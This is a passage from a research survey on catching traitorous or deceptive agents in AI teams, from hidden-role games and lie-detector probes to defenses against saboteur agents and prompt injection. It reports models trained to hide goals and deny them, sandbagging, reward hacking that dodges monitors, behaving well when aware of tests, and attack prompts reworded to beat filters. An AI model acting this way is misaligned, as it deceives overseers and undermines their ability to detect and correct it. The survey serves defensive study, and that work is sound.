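Detection is this slow because loyal members also make mistakes. If they always chose correctly, a single wrong choice would expose the traitor. In the warehouse, suppose honest robots drop 5% of their loads and C drops 10%. Each load C carries then provides about 0.02 nats of evidence, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 330 loads. At 20 loads an hour, that is roughly 17 hours, in which C drops about 17 more loads than an honest robot would.

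### What the bound leaves out

The bound does not determine when the evidence appears. If C works perfectly for 59 minutes and then wrecks the truck, the hour as a whole satisfies the bound, but the first 59 minutes provide no evidence. An observer who can see only behavior may be unable to distinguish a traitor that has not yet acted from a loyal member.

The assumption that everyone can see the full state also matters. Without it, C could misbehave only when neither A nor B is nearby, and its teammates wouldn't see that its policy differs from the cooperative one.

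The bound also doesn't work in reverse, because a member can behave very differently without doing harm. A newcomer that passes on the left instead of the right may look very abnormal and still be a good partner. A team that treats unfamiliar behavior as a sign of betrayal will exclude honest strangers, especially if it has practiced with only a few kinds of partner.

### What perfect players can achieve in hidden-role games

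In games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon, a few players are secretly traitors who know one another, and the loyal majority has to work out who they are. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) defines an equilibrium for these games as the loyal team's best policy against traitors who know that policy and respond as damagingly as possible.

The loyal team has to commit to a strategy first for the problem to make sense. If the traitors committed first, the loyal players could agree on a long random passphrase that the traitors' policies didn't include, and expose everyone who failed to say it. When the loyal team commits first, its guarantee covers every deceiver the rules allow, including ones nobody has met. Carminati and colleagues show how to compute it efficiently for a fixed number of players, provided the players can send private messages, the traitors are a minority and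 the traitors act as a single player.

Exact values have been computed for Avalon with five and six players. In the five-player game, three players are loyal and two are spies. The group sends teams on up to five missions, which need two, three, two, three and three players. A spy on a mission can secretly make it fail, and the loyal side needs three successes. In the version without special roles, the best possible loyal policy wins only 30% of games, although the loyal side would always win if everyone knew who the spies were.

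Carminati and colleagues prove that the spies lose nothing by letting both two-player missions, the first and third, succeed. The loyal side learns nothing about whom to trust from this cooperation, and it then needs one success in the three larger missions. Only one of the ten possible groups of three has no spies, and the loyal side gets three tries, so it wins 30% of the time.

The loyal side does much better when it has information that doesn't come from the spies' behavior. One version of Avalon adds Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the spies are. The spies win if they identify Merlin at the end, so Merlin takes a risk by using this knowledge openly. Even so, the loyal side's best win rate rises to 67%. It drops to 41% if Merlin doesn't know about one of the spies.

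Carminati and colleagues give an even simpler example. Three players each receive a card. Two of the cards say "loyal" and one says "traitor". The players elect a winner, and the winner's side wins the game. The traitor can claim to be loyal, so the loyal players can't do better than choosing at random, which wins them the game two thirds of the time.

Now suppose the two loyal cards have different marks, say a circle and a square, and everyone announces a mark. If the traitor says "circle", two players have said it, and the one who said "square" must be loyal. The same reasoning applies if the traitor says "square". The loyal players can now win every time against any traitor, however new its methods, because each of them has a piece of information that the traitor can't convincingly copy.

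These results give a limit on what perfect players could do under fixed rules. The best policies may rely on cryptographic protocols that look nothing like ordinary conversation, and the guarantee doesn't cover a spy that can take actions the rules leave out.

### Agents that hunt for hidden traitors

DeepRole, an early program for five-player Avalon with Merlin, learned only from games against itself. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, describe how it keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible assignments of roles. After each event, it updates the probability of an assignment r given the history h:

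b(r | h) ∝ b(r) · c(r, h) · Πᵢ P(player i's actions | r)

Here b(r) is the starting probability, and c is 0 if the assignment is logically impossible and 1 otherwise. For example, if a mission with two players fails, they can't both be loyal. The last term is how likely each player's actions would be in that role, which DeepRole calculates from its own policies. A spy that plays very differently from a DeepRole spy could therefore mislead it.

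Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole in more than 2,000 games with people whose play it had not trained on. When a person joined four DeepRole agents as a spy, the spies won 57.8% of games, compared with 65.6% when a fifth DeepRole agent was the spy instead. So human deceivers did less well than the DeepRole deceivers it had trained against. When DeepRole joined four people and played on the loyal side, that side won 51.4% of games, though there were only 37 of them, compared with 40.3% when a fifth person played instead.

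DeepRole's games with four people were a held-out test, and it mostly passed. It usually identified the spies quickly in games where three missions succeeded, but often failed to identify them in games where three missions failed. DeepRole also ignored all conversation, and nobody trained an adversary to exploit it.

Experiments with language models added conversation. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a version of *Among Us* in which four crewmates complete tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates learned to listen by predicting who the impostor was after each message, and to speak by earning a reward when a message made the other crewmates more certain of who it was. This doubled their win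 rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors against the crewmates, retrained the crewmates, and repeated the process. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% across runs. This is better evidence than most studies of hidden traitors provide, because these impostors had adapted to the crewmates they faced. The impostors learned to copy how crewmates talked and to accuse others, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them. But every impostor came from the same small language model and training method, so the test doesn't show how the crewmates would do against impostors built from a different model or trained another way.

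The behavior of some earlier crewmates shows why such tests are necessary. They all learned to stay silent in discussions and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of training, but an impostor that knew about it could have beaten it by keeping quiet. The researchers prevented it by freezing one crewmate's policy, so the others couldn't rely on everyone following a new convention.

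Self-play can also improve deception and detection together. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single language model learned Werewolf by playing both the villagers and the werewolves that hide among them. It became better at recognizing werewolves and at hiding its own identity. Werewolves that survived to the end had adopted a plausible villager role in about 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those that the villagers eliminated. But the model practiced against versions of itself, so its improvement is weak evidence that it could spot unfamiliar deceivers.

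The ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception don't necessarily improve at the same rate. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared 18 language models in another version of that game and found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. A team of such models could therefore get worse at finding traitors among its members even as every member became more capable.

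Most of these games are also played in text, so they leave out deception through movement and action. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves *Among Us* into Minecraft, where agents have to watch what others do as well as listen to what they say. This is closer to the warehouse, where C deceives its teammates by working slowly, without having to lie.

### Reading lies from inside a model

If C is a language model, a designer can examine its internal activity as well as its behavior. One way is to use an activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers inside a model's network while the model produces or reviews a statement. Researchers train the probe on examples of lies and honest statements, then test whether it recognizes another kind of lie. They usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest statement. Random guessing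 has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 100%.

Transfer between topics can look better than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each domain had only 12 facts, and all the lies had a similar form, so the probe may have learned that form instead of anything about lying. Testing a team against the same attacker with a different random seed would be similarly weak evidence that its defenses generalize.

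Probes have also done well on harder tests. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on examples in which a model was told to pretend to be dishonest. The probes had AUCs above 95% on new material, including deceptive statements by agents playing *Among Us*.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a much larger training set of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. A careful reader could spot every lie in it from the conversation alone, for example because the model contradicted a fact stated earlier. They then tested their probes on lies that no reader could spot without knowing the model.

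One of these tests used eight versions of a language model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. Each model had its own probe, so the test measured how well the probes transferred to a new kind of lie, not to a new model.

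| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden goals, five of the eight models | 90.4% to 99.7% |
| Hidden goals, two others | 81% and 83% |
| Hidden goal of doing badly at math | 63% |
| False answers to politically sensitive questions, all but the smallest model | 98% or more |

These results improve on those of earlier probes, which had been ineffective on seven of the same eight models. But the test left out some of the harder cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a separate monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning, and only the honest denials that it had not flagged.

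The probes were also not clearly better than a simpler method. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this method's median AUC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probes. At least for these denials, much of the information needed to detect a lie was available without a probe.

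### Where the probes fail

A probe can only learn from the differences between its training examples, and lies usually differ from honest statements in several ways at once. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three language models. For half the answers, the models played one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes had to tell these false answers from the answers the models gave as ordinary assistants. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play the character.

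To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth no longer went together with something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- In the persona test, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
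- In the compliance test, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it. For example, the model has to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "[11]" with "(13)".

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. Some had apparently learned to recognize unlikely answers or broken instructions, which is enough to score well when lies involve either one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that many lie-detector probes failed to generalize to one of its new honesty tests. Similarly, A and B's drop rule worked until a traitor sabotaged the team without dropping anything.

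Better training data can remove some of these shortcuts. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a simple probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and gave the best separation on the role-play answers. But the designers knew which three shortcuts they were testing for, and the probe could still rely on another that only a new kind of lie would reveal.

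Role-play also creates a problem that better data may not solve. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models steered business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. When a business customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe had an AUC of 99.7% and caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. When a free user asked the same question, the AUC fell to 75% and the probe caught only 2% of the denials.

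Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly detects no deliberate falsehood, even though the same network will promote Bird Labs to the next business customer. The model that hid its math ability may be a similar case, since the AUC for that model rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior.

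Even with the 94% detection rate, a team would face difficult decisions. If one model in a hundred had such a goal and the designer tested each model once, about two thirds of the models the probe flagged would be honest.

### Lying is not the same as betrayal

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately limited their probes to statements that a model believes are false, which avoids having to define deceptive intent. But a traitor can mislead its team without making any such statement. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) analyzed 1,100 games of *Among Us* between language models and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. A perfect detector of falsehoods would miss much of this equivocation. The impostors equivocated more under social pressure, although it rarely helped them win.

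Loyal members can also lie. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) distinguishes detecting a deceptive message in Avalon from detecting a player's role, because players on both sides may have reasons to lie. Merlin, for example, is loyal but has to hide what he knows. In Sarkar and colleagues' work, some crewmates invented evidence to persuade the others to eject the real impostor. A team that expelled every member it caught lying could lose the loyal members it most needed.

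Asking an agent directly about its intent avoids part of this problem. A traitor that denies having a hostile goal is making a false statement, which a probe could detect before any sabotage happens. This could catch a patient traitor that has so far behaved perfectly. But it works only if the model represents the goal as its own when asked, and the free users' version of the Bird Labs model apparently did not.

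Teams trained by reinforcement learning usually make no claims that could be true or false. A robot's policy, for example, may only choose where to move and when to lift. A designer could still train a probe on the robot's network to recognize sabotage, but the examples would have to come from known traitors, so the probe might learn those traitors' habits instead of anything common to all sabotage.

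## Do defenses for teams of language-model agents hold against new attacks?

Language-model agents act on what their teammates tell them, so a traitor can persuade the others to do their work badly, as well as doing its own badly. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing how team members confer and by training them against attackers. Several of these defenses do well against attacks absent from their training. However, the best result against attacks tailored to a defense comes from protecting a single agent from text planted by an outsider.

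### How the teams work and where attacks get in

A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or an email account. At each step, the model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a message or a command for a tool. The tool's output becomes part of that record. In a team, each agent also has a system prompt that sets out its role, and it reads messages from other members.

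In some teams, work passes along a chain, or every member can write to every other. Many others have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the user's request, hands out the parts and combines the results. Splitting up a request can hide a harmful aim. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmful request that two teams carried out for different reasons. In one team, the orchestrator recognized the danger, but the agent below it saw only its own step and went ahead. In the other, an agent saw the whole request and refused, so the orchestrator passed the job to another agent, which completed it.

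Attackers can also target a team at several points. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 300 test cases in five fields, including law and healthcare. In half of the cases, the attacker plants text in the user's request or in a tool's output. In the other half, the attacker changes the system prompts of one or more agents, which then produce nonsense, contradict one another or work together toward a harmful goal. Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten language models in three kinds of team and found the teams highly vulnerable.

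TAMAS can serve as a held-out test but not an adaptive one, because its attacks are fixed. Its "Byzantine" agents are also much more limited than the traitors in Byzantine fault tolerance, because each follows a written instruction instead of doing whatever would do the most damage.

### An attacker that can argue

A traitor in StarCraft picks from a short list of actions, such as moving or attacking, but a language-model traitor can write anything, so two attacks with the same purpose may look nothing alike. It can also give reasons, claim expertise or invent a fact. And because a language model reads information and instructions in the same stream of text, it can treat a sentence in a teammate's report as an instruction. Players in social deduction games can argue too, but they know from the start that someone in the group is lying.

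The attacker needs no training either. In *TodyComm*, Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) made saboteurs by telling a language model to pose as a senior expert and argue for a particular wrong answer. The instructions call for a confident opening and a subtle misreading of a rule or definition. Each saboteur ends its message by claiming to have noticed something the others may have missed and asking for its answer to be given priority.

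One message from a saboteur was often enough to mislead an agent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, an agent using the small model GPT-4.1-nano answered 70.6% of questions correctly alone and 37.3% after reading a saboteur's message. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its score fell from 84.0% to 32.7%.

Rewording an attack can also defeat a defense. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) took 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and travel while an attacker plants instructions in its tools' outputs. The original attacks tell the agent outright to do something harmful. Yang and colleagues rewrote them by hand so that the harmful step followed several reasonable ones in a plausible workflow. They kept the attacker's goal, the location of the text and the targeted tool the same. The table shows how often the attacks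 succeeded against three existing defenses.

| Defense | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

Meta-SecAlign trains the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions, while PIGuard and TSGuard are separate filters. All three failed much more often against the new wording, even though nobody had tuned it against them.

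### Averaging out a saboteur

Some teams are partly protected even though nobody designed a defense for them. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models a classic exercise from research on human groups. The team imagines it has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they would be. Its error is the total distance between its ranking and NASA's. Four agents discuss the problem for four rounds, and none has a special role.

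When one member had NASA's reasoning, the team did much worse than that member would have done alone. The team's error was 79% higher than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 82% higher when everyone knew. In the transcripts, the other members proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. The more they did this, the further the team fell behind the expert.

Pappu and colleagues then removed the expert, gave one member the worst possible ranking, and told it to make the team do badly. The team's results hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the habit of compromise that keeps a team from following an expert also keeps it from following a saboteur.

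Averaging shows why this could happen. If n members simply averaged their opinions, each would have a weight of 1/n. Suppose a saboteur ranks an item 15th and everyone else ranks it 4th. The average is 6.75 in a team of four and about 5.4 in a team of eight. An expert who knows that the item belongs in 1st place has no more weight than the saboteur. Larger teams did fall further behind their experts.

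This evidence is encouraging but limited. Pappu and colleagues ran each sabotage condition only three times, and they offer dilution as a hypothesis. Their saboteur followed a fixed instruction and started from an extreme position, which is the easiest kind to average away. A saboteur that pushed for small, plausible changes might pull the group further. Compromise also requires a middle ground, which may not exist when a team has to choose between two medicines.

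Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that the number of honest agents matters. An agent that received messages from six others answered 76.9% of MMLU questions correctly when all six were honest, 69.0% when two were saboteurs, 56.6% when three were, and 45.9% when four were. Two saboteurs among six senders did far less harm than one saboteur with no honest agent to counter it.

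### Learning whom to listen to

A team can learn which members to ignore instead of giving them all equal weight. In Fan and colleagues' system, TodyComm, six agents answer a question over four rounds, and some become saboteurs in the third or fourth round without announcing it. A small controller, separate from the language models, decides who may write to whom in each round and whose answers count at the end.

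The controller gives each agent i a score cᵢ between 0 and 1. The score depends on the agent's latest answer and reasoning, how far these have moved from its first response, and how they compare with those of the agents whose messages it has received. The controller leaves out agents with low scores and ranks the possible links between the rest by cᵢcⱼ, highest first. It then adds links in that order, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed a limit on messages. Reinforcement learning trains the controller to produce more correct final answers, without labels showing which agents are saboteurs and without changing the language models.

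With GPT-4.1-nano, teams using TodyComm got 72.1% of MMLU questions right with two saboteurs, 68.9% with three and 64.7% with four. AgentPrune, a rival method that fixes the links before the discussion starts, scored 69.3%, 55.3% and 53.4%. But on medical questions with two saboteurs, TodyComm scored 61.0%, compared with 66.7% for AgentPrune.

Fan and colleagues also trained the controller on one attack and tested it on another, using the model Qwen3-8B. In a targeted attack, the saboteur argues for a wrong answer assigned to it. In an untargeted attack, it picks an answer from a list that leaves out the correct one and argues for that. ARC-Challenge is another set of science questions. Each cell gives accuracy with two, three and four saboteurs.

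| Trained on | Tested on | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Targeted | 69.3% / 67.3% / 60.1% | 88.3% / 81.9% / 79.3% |
| Untargeted | Targeted | 69.9% / 65.4% / 49.7% | 87.6% / 85.0% / 76.9% |
| Targeted | Untargeted | 67.3% / 65.4% / 55.6% | 88.6% / 86.3% / 75.9% |
| Untargeted | Untargeted | 68.0% / 68.0% / 59.5% | 88.3% / 83.6% / 74.6% |

Changing the attack between training and testing made little difference with two or three saboteurs. The largest loss was on MMLU with four saboteurs. There, the controller trained on untargeted attacks scored about 10 points lower against targeted attacks than the controller trained on targeted attacks. The MMLU test has only 153 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

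The controller also worked nearly as well when other conditions changed one at a time between training and testing. With four saboteurs among six agents, GPT-4.1-nano teams scored 64.7% on MMLU when the controller had been trained under the test conditions, 64.1% when it had been trained on teams of only four agents, and 62.8% when it had been trained on medical questions.

A harder test changed the questions, the attack, the timing of the betrayals and the share of saboteurs at once. With random timing, saboteurs betray the team at unpredictable rounds.

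| Training | Test | 70% saboteurs in training, 40% in test | 40% saboteurs in training, 70% in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, targeted, random timing | MMLU, untargeted, fixed timing | 70.6% | 66.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, untargeted, fixed timing | MMLU, targeted, random timing | 68.6% | 45.1% |
| MMLU, untargeted, random timing | ARC-Challenge, targeted, fixed timing | 89.3% | 84.3% |
| MMLU, targeted, fixed timing | ARC-Challenge, untargeted, random timing | 88.3% | 67.9% |

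The worst results on MMLU (45.1%) and ARC-Challenge (67.9%) came from a controller trained with few saboteurs and predictable timing, then tested with many saboteurs and unpredictable timing. Controllers trained with random timing did much better. Designers may therefore gain more from varying when and how often saboteurs betray the team than from varying what they argue.

All of these are held-out tests at most. The saboteurs followed fixed written instructions, and none learned from its failures or tried to mislead the controller. The two attacks are also similar, since both produce a confident argument for a wrong answer.

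In Fan and colleagues' experiment, every agent is honest for the first two rounds, so a sudden change of answer later is suspicious. When they stopped the controller from comparing answers with each agent's first response, its MMLU score with four saboteurs fell from 64.7% to 53.3%. This comparison probably helps explain how the team can do well with four saboteurs out of six, where a simple majority vote would fail. A saboteur that argued for the same wrong answer from the start would show no such change.

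### Training attackers and defenders together

Other designers change the language models themselves. They train the agents against attacks that keep improving, much as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chain of three agents that analyze a problem, solve it and check the answer. In each training run, the program picks one agent and inserts an attack into its response and those of all later agents. The attacks come from a pool that the program evolves by altering and recombining prompts, trying them on the team and keeping those that work. Only the defenders learn by reinforcement. They earn 1 point if the final answer is safe and another half point if it is correct, and they lose points for unsafe or incorrect answers.

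The tests used existing collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. For teams of 1.5-billion-parameter models, attack success fell from 69% to 48% on HarmBench, from 22.6% to 17.4% on JailBreakV and from 17% to 13% on MultiJail. These are improvements on held-out attacks, but nearly half of the HarmBench attacks still worked. Accuracy on math problems also rose, from 43% to 48%.

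In *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), Pan, Zhang and colleagues replaced the evolving pool with attackers that learn. The attackers first train on about 4,000 examples of plain harmful questions rewritten as jailbreaks. They then rewrite prompts themselves and earn a reward when the team's final output is harmful. Each defender's reward depends on its own response as well as the team's output, so it gets no credit for an unsafe response that another agent fixes.

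Pan and colleagues tested the finished teams with three attack methods. NetSafe gives one member a malicious personality, AutoInject plants text in messages between members, and UserHijack alters the user's request. The table shows attack success for teams of three 7-billion-parameter agents that could all message one another. The ranges in the table cover three sets of tasks. The inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects harmful ones.

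| Attack | No defense | Inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSafe | 33.7% | 3.0% | 0% |
| AutoInject | 25.1–33.3% | 4.0–5.6% | 1.1–7.1% |
| UserHijack | 28.3–34.9% | 8.3–17.9% | 6.7–14.9% |

The NetSafe result is the closest of these to a test against a traitor, and the defense did very well. It had trained against attackers that wrote prompts, not against disloyal members, so it coped with a kind of attack it had not trained on. Training against attackers that learned also gave 12% lower attack success on NetSafe than training against a fixed pool of prompts, although the difference was small for the other two methods. But the untrained inspector did nearly as well in most of these tests, which suggests that the attacks were fairly easy to recognize.

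A team can also give a safe final answer after some of its members have behaved unsafely. On one set of math problems, AutoInject succeeded against the trained team only 3.3% of the time, yet on average 45.2% of the members behaved unsafely at some point. For an undefended team, the figures were 33.3% and 67.8%. The trained team seems to have been much better at correcting harmful content before the final answer than at keeping its members from producing it. Such correction would help little if a member had already done damage, for example by sending an email.

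AdvEvo-MARL passed a held-out test with several kinds of attack, but all three attack methods already existed. Pan and colleagues don't report testing the finished team against an adaptive attacker, meaning one trained against that team.

### An attacker that writes the whole task

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much more freedom but trains only a single agent to defend. The attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. The defender attempts each task several times. Another language model judges whether each attempt was safe and whether it met the legitimate part of the request, and the defender gains or loses a point for each judgment. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

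This setup can run into a form of self-sabotage. If the attacker writes a task that the defender fails in the same way every time, the attacker earns a high reward but the defender has no better attempt to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks with mixed results. If σ is the spread of the defender's rewards on a task and σ̄ is the average spread over a group of related tasks, the weight is

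w = 1 + λ(σ − σ̄) / max|σ − σ̄|

where the maximum is over the tasks in the group and λ controls how much the weights vary. The same weight applies to the attacker's learning and the defender's.

The table compares attack success against the original model, a defender trained against an attacker that kept writing new tasks without learning, and AgentSafeEvo. All three use Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Original model | Attacker that doesn't learn | AgentSafeEvo |
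|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentDojo | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |

An attacker that learns clearly helped on two of the benchmarks but made almost no difference on AgentDojo. The defender also got better at ordinary planning and tool use, so refusing to act does not fully explain its safety.

Wang and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 100 starting points not used in training. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the final defender. The defender had trained alongside this attacker, so this tested a known attack on new tasks. KataGo, by contrast, won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained with.

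The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentSafeEvo, because an attacker that invents the entire task has far more power than one that adds a few lines to a web page. Still, the defender's benchmark results are weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker that had learned to beat it. Wang and colleagues leave teams of agents to future work.

### Instructions hidden in tool outputs

CoDeL, a defense by Yang and colleagues, also protects a single agent but has faced a harder test. The attacker knows the user's request and which tools the agent can see, but it can write only where a tool would normally return text, such as the body of an email.

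During training, a search program looks for attacks that still work on the current defender. It arranges its choices in a tree, with the moment of attack at the top, then the method, then the exact text. At each branch, it follows the option v with the highest value of

(sᵥ / nᵥ) Lᵥ + C √(ln n / nᵥ)

Here nᵥ is the number of times the program has tried the option, sᵥ is how many of those attempts succeeded, and n is the number of attempts through the branch above. Lᵥ is the average delay between the agent reading the planted text and deviating from its task, as a share of the run's length. The program therefore favors attacks that succeed and take effect late. The second term steers the search toward rarely tried options, and C sets how strongly.

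The defender then trains on the attacks that worked. It gains 2 points for recognizing and refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying one out, with smaller rewards and penalties based on progress on the user's task. Over ten rounds of alternating search and training, attack success fell from 29.4% to 3.2%.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version against only AgentDojo's original attacks. During training, the attacks' success rate fell to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, which looks better than CoDeL's training results. But on the final AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against this version and 4.2% against CoDeL, so choosing between the two by training results would have meant choosing the weaker defense.

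Yang and colleagues then tested the defender, without further training, on AutoDojo and ASPI, two test suites that adapt their attacks to the defense.

| Defense | Attack success in AutoDojo | Attack success in ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeL | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign (best of three alternatives) | 18.9% | 17.45% |

These are the best results of any defense in this group against attacks tuned to the finished system. The tuned attacks still succeeded about two to three times as often as those in the ordinary AgentDojo test, which succeeded against CoDeL 4% or 5% of the time, depending on the language model. CoDeL's lead in ASPI is also fairly small.

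This test is close to the problem of new deceptive strategies because its attacks hide their purpose, take effect after a period of normal behavior, and adapt to the defense. However, it doesn't include a teammate. An email or a web page has no authority over the agent, so an agent that never obeys instructions in a tool's output will usually be right. A teammate's messages legitimately contain requests and advice, so an agent that ignored them all would be useless in a team. It has to judge whether the advice is good or whether the teammate is trustworthy.

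A traitor can also cause harm by doing its own part of the job badly, which leaves its teammates with flawed work but no instruction to refuse. CoDeL's attacker, meanwhile, can plant text but can't answer questions about it or build trust over several rounds of discussion.

### Have co-trained defenses passed equally hard tests?

Defenses should be tested against adaptive attacks. In a 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-tested published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed them.

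By this standard, Evo-MARL and AdvEvo-MARL have shown only that they handle attacks developed elsewhere, and AgentSafeEvo still loses about half the time to the attacker it trained against. CoDeL is the only one of the four tested against attacks that adapted to the finished defense. It did better than the alternatives against those attacks, AutoDojo and ASPI, but Nasr and colleagues used different ones, so CoDeL's results don't show that it would have survived their re-test.

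The risk from an 8.1% attack success rate also depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 57% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some tasks are likely to be much easier to attack than others, but an outsider who can plant text on many pages does not need a high success rate per attempt.

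The co-trained defenders also had only 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger models might respond differently to the same training. Attackers can train against a small model and then attack a larger one. Training only against Qwen3-8B raised the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attacker from 43.7% to 80.7% against the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

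## How far do these results apply to future misaligned AI agents?

A misaligned agent pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers gave most of the attackers described so far their hostile goals, but a misaligned agent would acquire its goal during ordinary training, perhaps without its developers noticing. The experiments suggest a short argument that today's defenses won't protect a team from such an agent:

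1. Defenses that beat the attackers they trained against usually lose to attackers trained against the finished defense.
2. A misaligned agent would adapt to the defense it faced.
3. So defenses trained on today's adversaries will fail against future misaligned agents.

The evidence for the first step is good when the attacker is an open opponent. New attackers beat retrained defenders in Go, in the runner-and-blocker game and in *Street Fighter II*. But some defenses held up fairly well against at least some new attacks. These include CoDeL and the version of KataGo trained for nine rounds, when it searched deeply. For hidden traitors, the first step is an extrapolation, because most of the evidence comes from held-out tests.

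The two premises also aren't enough to support the conclusion. In the experiments, attackers could practice against a frozen defender millions of times. A misaligned agent might get only one try, though it might be capable enough to succeed on it.

### Would a misaligned agent adapt?

Attackers in these experiments adapt through training, which changes their weights to favor whatever worked. But a deployed agent usually keeps the same weights. It could still reason about a defense during a task, or it could have learned to evade a similar one before its release.

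Many developers use an automated monitor to catch a model cheating on its training tasks, and they penalize the model when it's caught. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can accidentally teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, so a monitor that works early in training may miss most cheating later. This can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive. For example, if the designers penalized robot C whenever a camera recorded it dropping a load, C might learn to drop loads off camera.

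Evidence also suggests that models reason about the tests they face. OpenAI reports that this reasoning increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, and that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results. A team might therefore pass a test because the planted traitor noticed the test and behaved well.

An agent's goal determines whether it has any reason to evade a defense. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes schemers, which behave well in training because doing so serves a hidden long-term goal, from fitness-seekers, which want whatever training selects for, such as reward. A schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop behaving well. It never uses that reasoning in training, so it might lose it and become a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are easier to defend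 against at first, since many would settle for modest rewards and different copies generally don't share a goal. It also warns that vastly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

Evidence is mixed on how readily training produces such agents. In a study with OpenAI, Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI, taught models that their grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as their users, wanted something else. This shifted behavior toward what the grader wanted by 33% on average in an unmodified model and by 86% in a model trained to cheat for reward. The study also found that reward-seeking grows over training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

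### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Investigators from the evaluation organization METR and from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

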